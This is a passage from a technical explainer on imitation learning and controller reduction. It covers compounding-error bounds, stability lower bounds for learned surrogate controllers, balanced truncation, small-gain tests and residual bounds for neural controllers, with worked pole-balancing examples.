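*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the best-known result about compounding errors, which does not involve contraction. It bounds how much worse an imitator performs than the controller it copies. Suppose the imitator picks a different action with probability ε, averaged over the states the original controller visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the imitator's expected total penalty then exceeds the original's by at most T²ε.

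*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* informally derives a bound on an imitator's expected loss. Let εₜ be the probability of an error at step t, and suppose that, in the worst case, one mistake makes the imitator incur the maximum loss of 1 at that step and every later one. A mistake at step 1 then adds a loss of T, a mistake at step 2 adds T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is at most Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T, which is no more than T times the sum of the error probabilities, or T²ε, where ε is the average of the εₜ. It also can't exceed T, since the loss at each step is at most 1.

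Errors can actually grow quadratically, as the bound allows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor receives the previous output of a sequence and must produce the next. The predictor is trained on correct previous outputs but receives its own in use, so a wrong output leads to further wrong outputs until a second error happens to cancel the first. With an error rate of 0.1% and a sequence of 100 outputs, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes when given correct inputs and, by Kääriäinen's formula, 4.7 when given its own outputs.

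The error grows linearly with the run length T if the original policy can recover from a wrong action. Ross and colleagues prove the earlier bound uTε, where ε is the error rate measured on the imitator's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss. If the original policy returns to its usual course within a few steps, u is a small constant regardless of T. Recovery limits error growth here, as contraction does in the trajectory bounds.

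This analysis is of little use when actions are continuous. A surrogate that outputs −0.65x disagrees with a policy that outputs −0.70x in every state except zero, so ε is 1 and the bound of T² exceeds the largest possible cost. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. With n noiseless samples of a smooth function of one variable, a learner can reduce the average size of its error in proportion to 1/n and still almost never match the function exactly. For continuous actions, the theory therefore has to account for the size of an error and how the plant responds to it.

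### Smooth surrogates that fail exponentially

It would be natural to hope that a stable plant and a stable original are enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they are not. Their notion of stability, *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*, compares two runs of the same system with different starts and different inputs:

|xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁| ≤ Cρᵗ|x₁ − x′₁| + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ|uₖ − u′ₖ|,

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t, ρ is below 1, and C is at least 1. A difference in the start fades by the factor ρ at every step, and so does the effect of each past difference in input. The constant C allows a gap to widen for a while before it shrinks, which one-step contraction forbids. The definition can describe the plant by itself, with u as the action, or a loop, with u as an extra push on top of the controller's action.

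Suppose a learner has n recorded runs of the original policy and does not know the plant. There is a family of such problems in which every plant is stable by itself, every original policy keeps its plant stable, and all the functions involved are smooth. As n grows, the learner can match the original's actions ever more closely on states like those recorded. Yet for any method that returns a smooth, deterministic controller, the family contains a problem on which the controller's excess cost over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times that matching error, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200. The result applies to any such method that sees only the recorded runs, including those that use reward.

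The core of the proof is a pair of plants that look the same in the data. Each has a state with two coordinates, p and q, and an action that pushes on both. For one choice of the free parameter in their construction, the plants are:

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.25p + 0.375q + push on p | −0.9375p + 0.375q + push on p |
| Next q | −0.375p + 0.5q + push on q | 0.5q + push on q |
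| Original's push on p | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.9375p − 0.375q |
| Original's push on q | 0.375p | 0 |

Both plants settle to zero without control. In plant 1, p alone would grow by 25% per step, but the exchange with q counteracts this growth.

Now suppose the recorded runs start with p = 0. Both originals push on p with −0.375q, which exactly cancels the influence of q, so p stays at zero. The two plants therefore behave identically on these runs, as do the two originals, so no amount of data from such runs can distinguish either pair.

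A linear surrogate that matches the data must also push on p with −0.375q, plus some multiple a of p that the data do not determine. The −0.375q term cancels the effect of q on p that kept plant 1 stable. The loop now multiplies p by 1.25 + a in plant 1 and by −0.9375 + a in plant 2. Stability requires both multipliers to lie between −1 and 1, which is impossible because they are always 2.1875 apart. Even the best compromise, a = −0.156, makes the magnitude of p grow by about 9% per step in both plants. Taking no action would keep both plants stable, but it would not match the original's actions on q.

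To move p away from zero, the construction includes a second region of starting states, where the original policy's action follows a curved function that no learner can recover exactly from finitely many samples. The surrogate's small error there displaces p at the first step, and the loop then amplifies that displacement. The argument for linear surrogates also applies to smooth controllers, because they are nearly linear close to zero.

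Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version. They trained a small network on 8,192 runs to copy the original's actions, then ran it in the feedback loop for up to 32 steps. As training went on, the network's error on held-out data from the original fell, but its error in the loop rose. Random pushes kept the state closer to its target than any of the learned controllers did, because the plant is stable and the effects of random pushes die out.

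### Ways around the lower bound

Several kinds of controller get around this construction, as a scalar example shows. Suppose the learner does not know whether the plant is x' = 1.2x + u or its twin, x' = −1.2x + u. The surrogate u = −0.65x has a loop factor of 0.55 on the first and −1.85 on the twin, and no fixed multiple of x is stable on both. But a controller that alternates between −1.2x and +1.2x brings either plant to zero within two steps, because one of the two inputs exactly cancels the plant's own term. Choosing between the two at random also works in most runs. So does a deterministic but far from smooth rule that switches between them in ever narrower bands around zero.

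Robot engineers often use *action chunks*, in which the controller measures the state once and then executes several actions before measuring it again. In the simulation, chunks of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks do so whenever the plant is stable by itself. During a chunk, the controller does not react to the state, so it can't destabilize the plant, and errors fade on their own.

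These remedies are of limited use for predicting an existing controller. They make an imitator robust when the plant is unknown, but a surrogate that alternates, randomizes or plays actions in chunks does not describe how an original that reacts at every step responds to small displacements.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary copying is enough to keep the loss growing only in proportion to T if the recorded states are sufficiently spread out in every direction and both controllers are smooth. A smooth function that is small on average over a spread-out set of states is also small in the neighborhood of most of them, which is a premise of the tube argument. One way to get such data is to add noise to the original controller's actions while recording.

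The problem is worse if the plant itself may be unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can then double with every step, up to a ceiling, for every learning method and every kind of controller, including chunked and non-smooth ones. For a run of 100 steps, for example, the proof needs a state with at least 43 coordinates.

These lower bounds all apply to a learner who has only recordings. Someone who has the network itself can usually run it on any state to see its action. In the two-plant example, one such query is enough to find the missing coefficient, which the surrogate can then copy. At p = 0.1 and q = 0, the original for plant 1 pushes on p with −0.125, and the original for plant 2 pushes with +0.094.

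Knowing the plant's equations is also enough, because anyone who has them can compute the surrogate's loop factor and reject every candidate that fails to contract. Simchowitz and colleagues state that their negative result depends on the learner not knowing the plant. Even with that knowledge, searching only among stabilizing controllers may take a lot of computation.

Queries and a plant model help only if someone uses them to examine the surrogate's feedback loop. Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, give an example from fusion research in which a surrogate looks nearly perfect on the original's runs. The original controller applies a field that cancels the plasma's own electric field, so disturbances die away. Every disturbance starts as a ripple of one wavelength. The surrogate cancels ripples of that wavelength perfectly, but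 it ignores ripples of one shorter wavelength and adds a tiny constant push at that shorter wavelength.

When the original policy is in control, the shorter ripple never appears, and the surrogate's action error is just the tiny push. Once the surrogate is in control, that push starts the shorter ripple, which grows like e^(0.257t) because the surrogate does not cancel it as the original would. That difference in actions would make the error easy to see on the surrogate's own runs. Making the push a thousand times smaller delays the same damage by only about 27 time units. Xia and colleagues prove that if the error stays small on the surrogate's own runs, the instability grows at most polynomially with time.

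They contrast this with linear plants that have finitely many coordinates, where a linear surrogate with a small enough action error is guaranteed to be stable if the original is linear and stable and its runs vary in every direction of the state space. The scalar plant meets this condition on variation if the runs start from different values of x, but the two-plant example does not because p never varies.

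### Jumps in a tree

A decision tree with constant actions is not smooth, so the lower bound for smooth controllers does not cover it. This is not an advantage by itself, because the tree's jumps come from fitting and were not designed to stabilize the plant. The surrogate-loop bound does not apply either, because the tree's loop does not contract anywhere. Within a leaf the action is constant, so nearby states separate by the plant's own factor of 1.2 at each step. Nearby states on opposite sides of a threshold get different actions and land far apart at the next step.

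Suppose a tree controls the scalar plant by copying u = −0.70x with a push of −0.22 for x between 0 and 0.63 and +0.22 for x between −0.63 and 0, the original's average pushes in those ranges. From x = 0.1, the next state is 0.12 − 0.22 = −0.1 and the one after that is 0.1 again, so the state alternates between these two values forever. From x = 0.15, the states are −0.04, 0.17, −0.01, 0.20, 0.02 and −0.19. The state stays within 0.22 of zero but never settles, and the push changes direction at almost every step, which engineers call chatter. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree switched between its fixed forces in a similar way.

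A leaf that applies no push produces a slower cycle, which the original policy does not have. If the tree applies no push for x between −0.1 and 0.1, and a push of −0.105 for x between 0.1 and 0.2, a state starting at x = 0.05 grows by 20% per step and leaves the inner leaf at step 4. One push returns it to 0.02, and it then takes nine steps to leave the inner leaf again.

The original-loop bound still applies, because it requires only that the surrogate's action error be small, and it limits the size of the cycles. Across a leaf of width w, the original's action varies by 0.7w, so a constant action at the middle of that range is off by at most 0.35w. With r = 0.5, the tree's state then stays within 0.7w of the original's, which is 0.07 for leaves of width 0.1. For the weak controller u = −0.22x, the same leaves have a smaller action error, at most 0.011, but the factor of 50 raises the bound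 on the state gap to 0.55.

This calculation requires every leaf that the tree's loop visits to be narrow. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study a closely related problem, in which a learner imitates continuous actions with a finite set of them. They find that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the length of the run if the dynamics are stable and the policy varies smoothly enough. One version of their smoothness condition ignores jumps below a set size. Rounding to a fixed grid limits the error in every state, but a set of actions fitted to data may be accurate on average over the original's runs and still violate the smoothness condition, in which case the loss can be large. A fitted tree carries the same risk because its leaves may be narrow in the states where the original spends its time and wide in the neighboring states that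 the tree's own cycle reaches.

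## How much approximation error can a linear feedback loop absorb?

When the plant and both controllers are linear, engineers can calculate how each of them responds at every frequency, which gives far more precise answers than a single worst-case action error. In *controller reduction*, an engineer replaces a controller that has many stored variables with one that has few, aiming to keep the loop stable and its performance similar. Engineers do this because standard design methods usually return a controller with as many stored variables as the plant model. That is often too many for practical use, as Varga and Anderson (2002) note in *Frequency-Weighted Balancing Related Controller Reduction*.

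Jussiau, Leclercq and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers*, faced this problem in simulations of flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices from alternate sides. They stabilized the flow in rounds, adding a new controller to those already running each time. The number of stored variables would have grown with every round, so they replaced the combined controller with a smaller approximation each time.

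The falling pole can serve as the example again. Its plant is G = 1/(s − 1). Suppose the original controller is

u = −5y + ξ, with dξ/dt = −10ξ + 6y.

The stored variable ξ is 0.6 times a running average of the lean over roughly the last tenth of a time unit. The controller's transfer function is K = −5 + 6/(s + 10). The surrogate K̂ = −5 leaves out ξ, so the residual's transfer function is Δ = K − K̂ = 6/(s + 10). Its gain peaks at 0.6, when the lean is constant.

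### Which stored variables to drop

A general linear controller has the form dξ/dt = Aξ + By and u = Cξ + Dy, where ξ is a list of stored variables and A, B, C and D are matrices. A stored variable matters only if the measurements move it and it moves the action. *Balanced truncation*, a standard reduction method, captures these two effects in two matrices called Gramians, which solve

A W_c + W_c Aᵀ + B Bᵀ = 0

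Aᵀ W_o + W_o A + Cᵀ C = 0.

The controllability Gramian W_c describes how strongly measurements excite each combination of stored variables. The observability Gramian W_o describes how much action each combination produces as it decays. The method needs a stable controller because some combinations never decay in an unstable one.

In the example, A = −10, B = 6 and C = 1, so W_c = 1.8 and W_o = 0.05. Neither number means much alone, because both depend on the units of ξ. Recording ξ in units a hundred times smaller changes them to 18,000 and 0.000005 without changing the controller's behavior. Their product is 0.09 in both cases, and its square root, 0.3, is the *Hankel singular value* of ξ.

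With several stored variables, the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_c W_o. Breiten, Morandin and Schulze (2021), in *Error bounds for port-Hamiltonian model and controller reduction based on system balancing*, describe the change of coordinates that gives the method its name. In the new coordinates, both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. Each new variable is then as easy to excite as it is to observe, and a single number measures its importance. The engineer keeps the first r variables and deletes the rest. If no deleted value equals a kept one, the reduced controller is stable, and its error obeys

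‖K − K̂‖ ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ),

where ‖·‖ is the peak gain. Deleting ξ from the example leaves exactly the surrogate K̂ = −5. The bound is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is also the true peak gain of the omitted term.

When a system operates outside a feedback loop, as an audio filter typically does, the original and simplified versions receive the same input, so a small peak gain of their difference means a small difference in output. A controller's input depends on its own past actions, so the two versions can receive different inputs. Ren and colleagues point out that a tight bound on the controller's error does not by itself give a tight bound on the loop's performance.

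To see this, change the −5 in both controllers to −1.5. The omitted term is the same, and so are both Gramians, the Hankel singular value and the error bound. But the original now drops the pole, while its surrogate still balances it:

| | K̂ = −5 | K̂ = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted term | 6/(s + 10) | 6/(s + 10) |
| Peak gain of the omitted term | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Surrogate's loop, from push to lean | 1/(s + 4) | 1/(s + 0.5) |
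| Peak gain of the surrogate's loop | 0.25 | 2 |
| Product of the two peak gains | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Equation for the original's loop | s² + 14s + 34 = 0 | s² + 10.5s − 1 = 0 |
| Solutions | −3.13 and −10.87 | 0.094 and −10.59 |
| Original's loop | stable | unstable |

The equations come from setting s − 1 − K(s) = 0 and multiplying by s + 10. Each solution λ belongs to a *mode*, a part of the response that changes like e^(λt). (Engineers call λ a pole, but here "pole" means the stick on the cart.) The mode with λ = 0.094 doubles every 7.3 time units. It grows because the original policy pushes back against a slow lean with only 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 per unit of lean, and keeping the pole upright takes more than 1.

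### The small-gain condition

The product of the two peak gains comes from a short derivation. In the original's loop, the action is u = K̂y + Δy + e. The term Δy acts like an extra shove on the surrogate's loop, which turns shoves into leans through

X = (I − GK̂)⁻¹G.

If ŷ is the lean that the surrogate's loop produces under the same disturbances, then

y = ŷ + XΔy.

Δ turns a lean into an extra push, X turns that push into an extra lean, and the cycle repeats. Each round trip multiplies the signal's size by at most g = ‖X‖ ‖Δ‖. If g is below 1, the total stays bounded by 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) times the original signal's size. This is the *small-gain theorem*: two stable systems connected in a loop form a stable loop if the product of their peak gains is below 1.

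The same equation also limits the gap between the trajectories. Since y − ŷ = XΔy, the root-mean-square gap over time is at most g/(1 − g) times the root mean square of ŷ. For K̂ = −5, this limit is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%. Under a constant shove of size 1, the surrogate's loop settles at a lean of 0.250 and the original's at 0.294. The original's lean is 17.6% larger, so the gap equals the limit in this case.

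Like the surrogate-loop bound for trajectories, this analysis starts from the surrogate's loop and needs only one fact about the original policy, a limit on the peak gain of its residual. In the earlier scalar examples, the factor L/(1 − r̂) is the peak gain of the surrogate's loop.

Control engineers usually apply the result in the other direction. They know that the original stabilizes the plant and want to be sure that the reduced controller will too. Ren and colleagues trace the standard condition to *Controller Reduction* (1989), by Anderson and Liu. Neither controller has to be the simpler one, so it can be stated with the surrogate as the starting point. If K̂ stabilizes G, then K does too, provided that

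1. K and K̂ have the same number of unstable modes, and neither has a mode that neither grows nor decays, and
2. either (I − GK̂)⁻¹GΔ or ΔG(I − K̂G)⁻¹ has a gain below 1 at every frequency.

If both controllers have the same unstable part, or none, Δ is stable and the round-trip argument above is a complete proof. If only the number of unstable modes matches, Ren and colleagues prove the result by gradually increasing the residual from zero to its full size. The loop could become unstable during this increase only if one of its modes crossed from decay to growth, and the second requirement rules out such a crossing at every frequency.

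A simpler but stricter version of the second requirement is ‖Δ‖ < 1/‖X‖. The surrogate's loop can absorb any residual smaller than 1/‖X‖, so this number is a stability margin. It is 4 for K̂ = −5, 0.5 for K̂ = −1.5 and 0.05 for K̂ = −1.05. In the last case, the actions of an original with K = −0.99 differ from its surrogate's by only 6% in every state, yet the original lets the pole fall. So no fixed level of action accuracy is enough for all loops. Jussiau and colleagues note that their design method, linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, can produce loops with arbitrarily small margins, so they check the margins afterwards.

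The average action error on recorded states cannot replace ‖Δ‖ either. The omitted term in the example has a gain of 0.6 for slow leans but only 0.19 for an oscillation at 30 radians per time unit. A log that contained mostly such fast oscillations would make the residual look about a third of its true size.

### Unstable modes in the controller

The requirement on unstable modes is needed because some controllers are unstable on their own but still stabilize the plant, since the loop stops their unstable modes from growing. Suppose the original is K = −5 + 0.01/(s − 0.1) and the surrogate is again K̂ = −5. The omitted term has a gain of at most 0.1 at any frequency, and multiplying by the surrogate loop's 0.25 gives 0.025, far below 1, so the surrogate meets the second requirement. But the original contains a stored variable that grows by about 10% per time unit, and the loop influences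 it too weakly to stop it. The original's loop therefore has a mode with λ = 0.102 and is unstable.

Ren and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for stability that does not depend on how many unstable modes a reduced controller keeps. Suppose K̂ stabilizes the plant G, and let Δ = K − K̂. Then K also stabilizes G if Δ(I − GK̂)⁻¹ is stable and both (I − GK̂)⁻¹GΔ and Δ(I − GK̂)⁻¹G are stable with peak gains below 1. The proof writes every response of the loop with K in terms of the responses of the loop with K̂ and the factor (I − XΔ)⁻¹, where X = (I − GK̂)⁻¹G. This factor is stable by the small-gain theorem.

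The condition allows Δ to be unstable if the starting loop cancels the instability. In a loop with one measurement and one action, this is possible only if the starting controller already contains the unstable mode. The condition can therefore be met when someone starts from the original and drops an unstable mode, but when they start from the surrogate, any unstable mode that only the original has will violate it. For this reason, a surrogate meant for prediction should keep the original's unstable modes.

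In one example, Ren and colleagues took a controller with three modes, two of them unstable, and removed the slower-growing unstable one. The loop stayed stable, as guaranteed by a related theorem for loops with one measurement and one action. But the LQG cost, which is the long-run average of the squared output plus the squared action when random noise disturbs the loop, fell from 343.2 to 58.2. Someone who used the reduced controller as a surrogate would therefore have underestimated the original's LQG cost by a factor of about six.

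Engineers sometimes ignore the matching rule and check the result instead. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) describes a design method that returned unstable controllers. When reducing them, the designers replaced each growing mode with a decaying one, and the loop generally stayed stable. They then checked the reduced loop's stability directly, along with its phase margin, which is roughly how much extra delay the loop tolerates. Checking an original policy this way would require a complete linear model of it, which would make the surrogate unnecessary for this purpose.

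### From stability to cost

A loop can be stable and still perform much worse than its surrogate. Ren and colleagues also bound the LQG cost J. If ‖Δ‖ < 1/‖X‖, then

J(K) ≤ (J(K̂) + S₁ + S₂) / (1 − ‖X‖ ‖Δ‖)².

S₁ shrinks in proportion to the size of the residual, and S₂ shrinks with its square. Both otherwise depend only on the loop of the starting controller, here the surrogate. The guarantee weakens quickly near the margin because of the denominator, which multiplies the cost by 1.38 when the product is 0.15, as in the example with K̂ = −5, and by 100 when the product is 0.9.

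In their experiments, Ren and colleagues reduced known controllers and compared the costs. The first controller had one unstable mode and two stable ones. They kept the unstable mode and reduced the stable part from two stored variables to one, once by balanced truncation and once by *modal truncation*, which deletes the mode that contributes least:

| Controller | Peak gain of the omitted term | LQG cost |
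|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 8.0552 |
| Balanced truncation | 0.0000027 | 8.0552 |
| Modal truncation | 0.0580 | 8.9928 |

Balanced truncation's perfect match is partly due to the choice of controller. The controller's two stable modes decay at almost the same rate, about 2.15 and 2.18, so one stored variable can replace both. Modal truncation cannot merge the modes and has to delete one.

A second experiment varied the size of the omitted term by adding a small stable mode to each of five randomly generated controllers at 30 different strengths. It measured how much the control cost changed when the mode was removed. The relative change grew almost in proportion to the mode's peak gain, but the slope differed between controllers. Omitting a term of a given size therefore changed the cost much more in some loops than in others, and those loops could not have been identified from the term's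 peak gain alone.

Thirty more random trials compared the two reduction methods. Balanced truncation left the cost almost unchanged, while modal truncation sometimes raised and sometimes lowered it. Ren and colleagues suggest that engineers try both because modal truncation occasionally yields a much better controller, but this advice applies only to choosing a replacement.

### Fitting hardest where the loop is sensitive

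Since the loop amplifies some errors more than others, it makes sense to reduce a controller with those errors in mind. Anderson and Liu's 1989 paper argues that controller reduction is often best posed as a frequency-weighted problem. Instead of minimizing ‖K − K̂‖, the engineer minimizes

‖W_o (K − K̂) W_i‖,

where the weights W_o and W_i are transfer functions that are large at the frequencies where errors matter most. Varga and Anderson (2003), in *Accuracy-enhancing methods for balancing-related frequency-weighted model and controller reduction*, list the usual choices. To protect stability, they set W_o = (I − GK)⁻¹G and W_i = I, in the sign convention used here. The weighted error is then exactly the quantity that has to stay below 1 in the stability condition, calculated on the original's loop.

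To protect performance as well, they keep this W_o and set W_i = (I − GK)⁻¹, which describes how measurement disturbances reach the controller once the loop is closed. The fit is then closest for signals that the controller will receive and whose errors the loop will amplify.

The pole again shows how much the weighting can matter. Let the original be K = −1.5 − 6/(s + 10), with a minus sign this time, so that the stored variable helps to push the pole upright. Balanced truncation deletes the variable and gives K̂ = −1.5. Another method, *singular perturbation approximation*, assumes that the variable settles instantly, which preserves the response to constant signals and gives K̂ = −2.1. The two surrogates have the same peak action error:

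| Controller | Peak action error | Error weighted by the surrogate's loop | Lean under a constant shove of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K̂ = −1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.00 |
| K̂ = −2.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Original | – | – | 0.91 |

The first surrogate's error is largest on slow leans, to which the loop is most sensitive, while the second's is largest on fast oscillations, which hardly move the pole. Only the second passes the stability test on its own loop. It also predicts the steady lean exactly, whereas the first predicts one more than twice as large.

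For larger controllers, engineers often use a procedure that Enns proposed in 1984. They split the controller into a stable and an unstable part, calculate weighted versions of the two Gramians for the stable part, apply balanced truncation with these Gramians, and add the unstable part back unchanged. The reduced controller keeps all of the original's unstable modes, but with weights on both sides, the truncated part may also be unstable and add new ones. Varga and Anderson warn that the approximation is occasionally poor even with a single weight.

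The paper proposes modified Gramians that guarantee a stable result. It also compares the two ways of removing variables in a small test on a weighted fourth-order system. Singular perturbation approximation had the smaller weighted error at every size, for example 1.405 against 2.112 with one variable left and 0.065 against 0.112 with three. The paper suggests this is because the method makes no error on constant signals, and the weights were largest at low frequencies.

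Higher frequencies are sometimes the critical ones. In *Order reduction for closed-loop systems*, Bacon derives weights from Nyquist's stability theory, which determines whether a loop is stable from how GK varies with frequency. The factor (I − GK)⁻¹ becomes large where GK is close to 1, meaning that a signal returns from a trip around the loop with nearly its original size and timing. A small controller error at such a frequency can destabilize the loop. Errors matter less where GK is very small, because the plant barely responds to the controller, or very large, because feedback corrects most of the error's effect on the measurement.

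### When the plant model is the simplified part

The test requires a model of the plant, and a model of a complex plant is usually simplified too. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) show in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* that this simplification can undermine the test's conclusion even if the model keeps every unstable mode.

A feedback controller fails if the model used to design it leaves out an unstable mode. In simulations of a flexible arm with 20 sections, balanced upright, only one mode, a bending motion, is unstable. One common way of training a small model of the arm left out that motion, and the controller designed on that model let the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

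Their counterexample shows that keeping the unstable modes is not enough. The plant has three state variables and moves in steps. The first variable grows by 20% per step without control. The other two, here called p and q, are stable together:

p' = 0.5q + w

q' = 0.5p,

where w is a push on p and a second push acts on the first variable. Balanced truncation of the stable part keeps p and drops q, so the simplified model is just p' = w. Lutkus and colleagues then choose a controller that cancels the first variable completely and pushes on p with w = 0.9p. In the simplified model, p shrinks by 10% per step.

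In the real plant, q returns part of the signal one step later. Starting from p = 1 and q = 0, the simplified model predicts that p will be 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 over the next four steps. The true values are 0.90, 1.06, 1.18 and 1.33. In the long run p grows by about 12% per step, because the feedback that stabilized the unstable part of the plant also destabilized the rest.

This result doesn't contradict the error bound for balanced truncation, which limits only how differently the two plants respond to the same inputs. The truncation was also coarse, since the dropped Hankel singular value (0.60) is about half the kept one (1.19). And the controller is a strange choice, because p would have died away without any input.

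The small-gain test would have revealed the problem. The simplified plant's error has a peak gain of 1/3, and the simplified loop can turn an error in p into a push nine times as large. The product of these gains is 3, and the test requires it to be below 1. If the push is w = kp with k between 0 and 1, the product is k/(3(1 − k)), which is below 1 exactly when k is below 0.75. The real loop also becomes unstable at k = 0.75, but the simplified model alone predicts stability for every k below 1.

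### Why the test is often too strict

In that example, the test's threshold matches the true stability limit. More often, the test rejects loops that are stable, because peak gain does not capture the direction or timing of an error. With K̂ = −1.5 and an omitted term of −6/(s + 10), the product of the peak gains is 1.2, just as it was with the opposite sign. But this omitted term pushes against the lean, and the original's loop is stable because its equation, s² + 10.5s + 11 = 0, has only negative solutions. The loop remains stable with an omitted term of −c/(s + 10) for any positive c.

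Other arguments can use such information. Breiten and colleagues study plants that generate no energy and design LQG controllers that share this property. Connecting two such systems in the right way cannot create energy, however strongly they act on each other. Breiten and colleagues also reduce these controllers and bound the resulting error in the gap metric, a different measure of the distance between systems.

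Multiplying two peak gains also combines worst cases that may occur at different frequencies. For the surrogate K̂ = −2.1, the loop's peak gain is 0.91 and the residual's is 0.6, so their product is 0.55. But the loop is most sensitive to slow signals and the residual is largest for fast ones, so the peak gain of the two in series is only 0.05. Calculating this combined peak requires the residual's gain at each frequency, not just its maximum.

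Cost bounds are even looser because they combine many such inequalities. In the example where removing an unstable mode cut the LQG cost from 343.2 to 58.2, Ren and colleagues report that their upper bound on the new cost was far above 343.2.

When the product is above 1, the peak gains alone therefore cannot settle whether the original is stable. For K̂ = −1.5, the limit allows residuals with a peak gain below 0.5. A constant residual of exactly +0.5 gives K = −1, with which a leaning pole stays where it is and a steady push, however light, eventually topples it. The residual's peak gain alone cannot rule out this case, so relaxing the limit requires more knowledge of the original controller.

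## Do such guarantees carry over to neural controllers?

A neural network has no transfer function, so engineers can't calculate its gain at each frequency as they can for a linear controller. They can still treat the residual as an extra push on the surrogate's loop, as in the small-gain argument. Let d(x) be the original controller's action minus the surrogate's in state x. The original's action is then π(x) = π̂(x) + d(x), and its loop is

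x' = f(x, π̂(x) + d(x)).

This equation is exact for any network. If the surrogate's loop stays safe under every push up to some size, and the residual never exceeds that size, the network's loop is safe too.

Suppose the plant is again x' = 1.2x + u, but the surrogate is now u = −0.7x. The original is a network that outputs −0.7x + d(x), so its loop is x' = 0.5x + d(x). Suppose also that |x| must never exceed 1. From any state in that range, 0.5x is at most 0.5 in size, so if the residual d(x) is also at most 0.5 in size, the next state stays in the range, and so does every later one. It is therefore enough to check the residual for |x| up to 1, whatever the network does elsewhere. The check has to cover that whole range, though, because a residual of 0.6 near x = 1 could send the state to 1.1, where the residual has not been checked.

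A smaller residual allows a stronger conclusion. If |d| is at most 0.1, the same sum as in the trajectory bounds gives

|xₜ| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 0.2.

The effect of the starting state dies out, and the state ends up within 0.2 of zero.

The state converges to zero only if the residual shrinks with it. If |d(x)| is at most 0.3|x|, then |x'| is at most 0.8|x|, so the state shrinks by at least a fifth at every step. Any factor below 0.5 in place of 0.3 also guarantees convergence, which is the small-gain condition for this loop. A network whose residual at x = 0 is 0.001 cannot hold the state at zero, though an error that small would rarely matter in practice.

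This makes a tree with constant leaves an awkward surrogate. The tree that pushed with −0.22 or +0.22 near zero differs from u = −0.7x by 0.22 at x = 0, however well it fits elsewhere. With such a surrogate, we can use the argument to show that the network's state ends up near the target, but not that it settles there. Using a linear formula near the target avoids the problem.

### Lyapunov functions and input-to-state stability

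In the scalar loop without a residual, the distance to the target shrinks at every step, but with several state variables it can grow for a while even in a stable loop. For example, a pole that is upright but still swinging has to lean before it can come back. Control theorists therefore look for a *Lyapunov function* V(x), which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path of the loop. For the pole, it might combine the squared angle and the squared angular velocity, much as mechanical energy does. Anyone who finds such a function knows that the loop is stable without having to solve for its paths.

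A disturbance can stop V from falling when the state is close to the target. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, apply a standard calculation of how close. Suppose that V falls at a rate of at least k₃|x|² in the undisturbed loop, that the slope of V is at most k₄|x|, and that the plant turns an action difference of δ into a change of at most Lδ in the state's velocity. With a residual of at most δ,

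dV/dt ≤ −k₃|x|² + k₄|x|Lδ.

The right-hand side is negative whenever |x| is larger than k₄Lδ/k₃, so V keeps falling until |x| is about that small. If V rises more steeply in some directions than in others, the bound on the final distance is larger by a constant factor, but it is still proportional to the largest residual. For the pole loop dy/dt = −2y + d, the function V = y² gives k₃ = 4, k₄ = 2 and L = 1. The final lean is then at most δ/2, which agrees with the peak gain of 1/2 calculated earlier for this loop.

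The general property is *input-to-state stability*:

|xₜ| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(max |d|),

where β fades to zero over time and γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with its size. In the scalar example, β is 0.5ᵗ|x₀| and γ is 2 max |d|. The incremental version used for the lower bounds on imitation compares two runs of the same system, whereas this one compares a single run with the target. It can therefore support a verdict, such as "the pole ends up within two degrees of upright", but it doesn't show that the original and the surrogate follow the same path. One could approach the target from the left and the other from the right, and both would meet the bound.

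Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also showed in simulation that the usual accuracy measures are a poor guide to stability. They trained networks to imitate an optimal controller for an unstable, fluid-like system with 64 state variables. Many networks with good test accuracy failed to stabilize it. One followed the optimal path closely until about time 15 and then lost control. Better accuracy helped on average, but some very accurate networks still failed.

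They then built a linear controller into the network. Apart from a smooth limit on the size of the action, the new controller is

u = (linear controller's action) + N(x) − N(x*),

where N is a network and x* is the target. This is a surrogate plus a residual by design, and the residual is exactly zero at the target. Every controller of this form stabilized the system from all 100 test states, including controllers with very low test accuracy. The result fits the requirement that the residual shrink near the target. It is no proof of stability, because nothing in the design limits how quickly the learned part grows away from x*.

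### The same theorem with the roles exchanged

Most theorems of this kind come from research on *model predictive control* (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller measures the state, plans its next actions by solving an optimization problem, and carries out only the first. Engineers can often prove that the resulting feedback loop is stable and stays within its limits, but the optimization may be too slow for cheap hardware. They therefore train a network to imitate the MPC controller and treat the network's error as a disturbance on the MPC loop.

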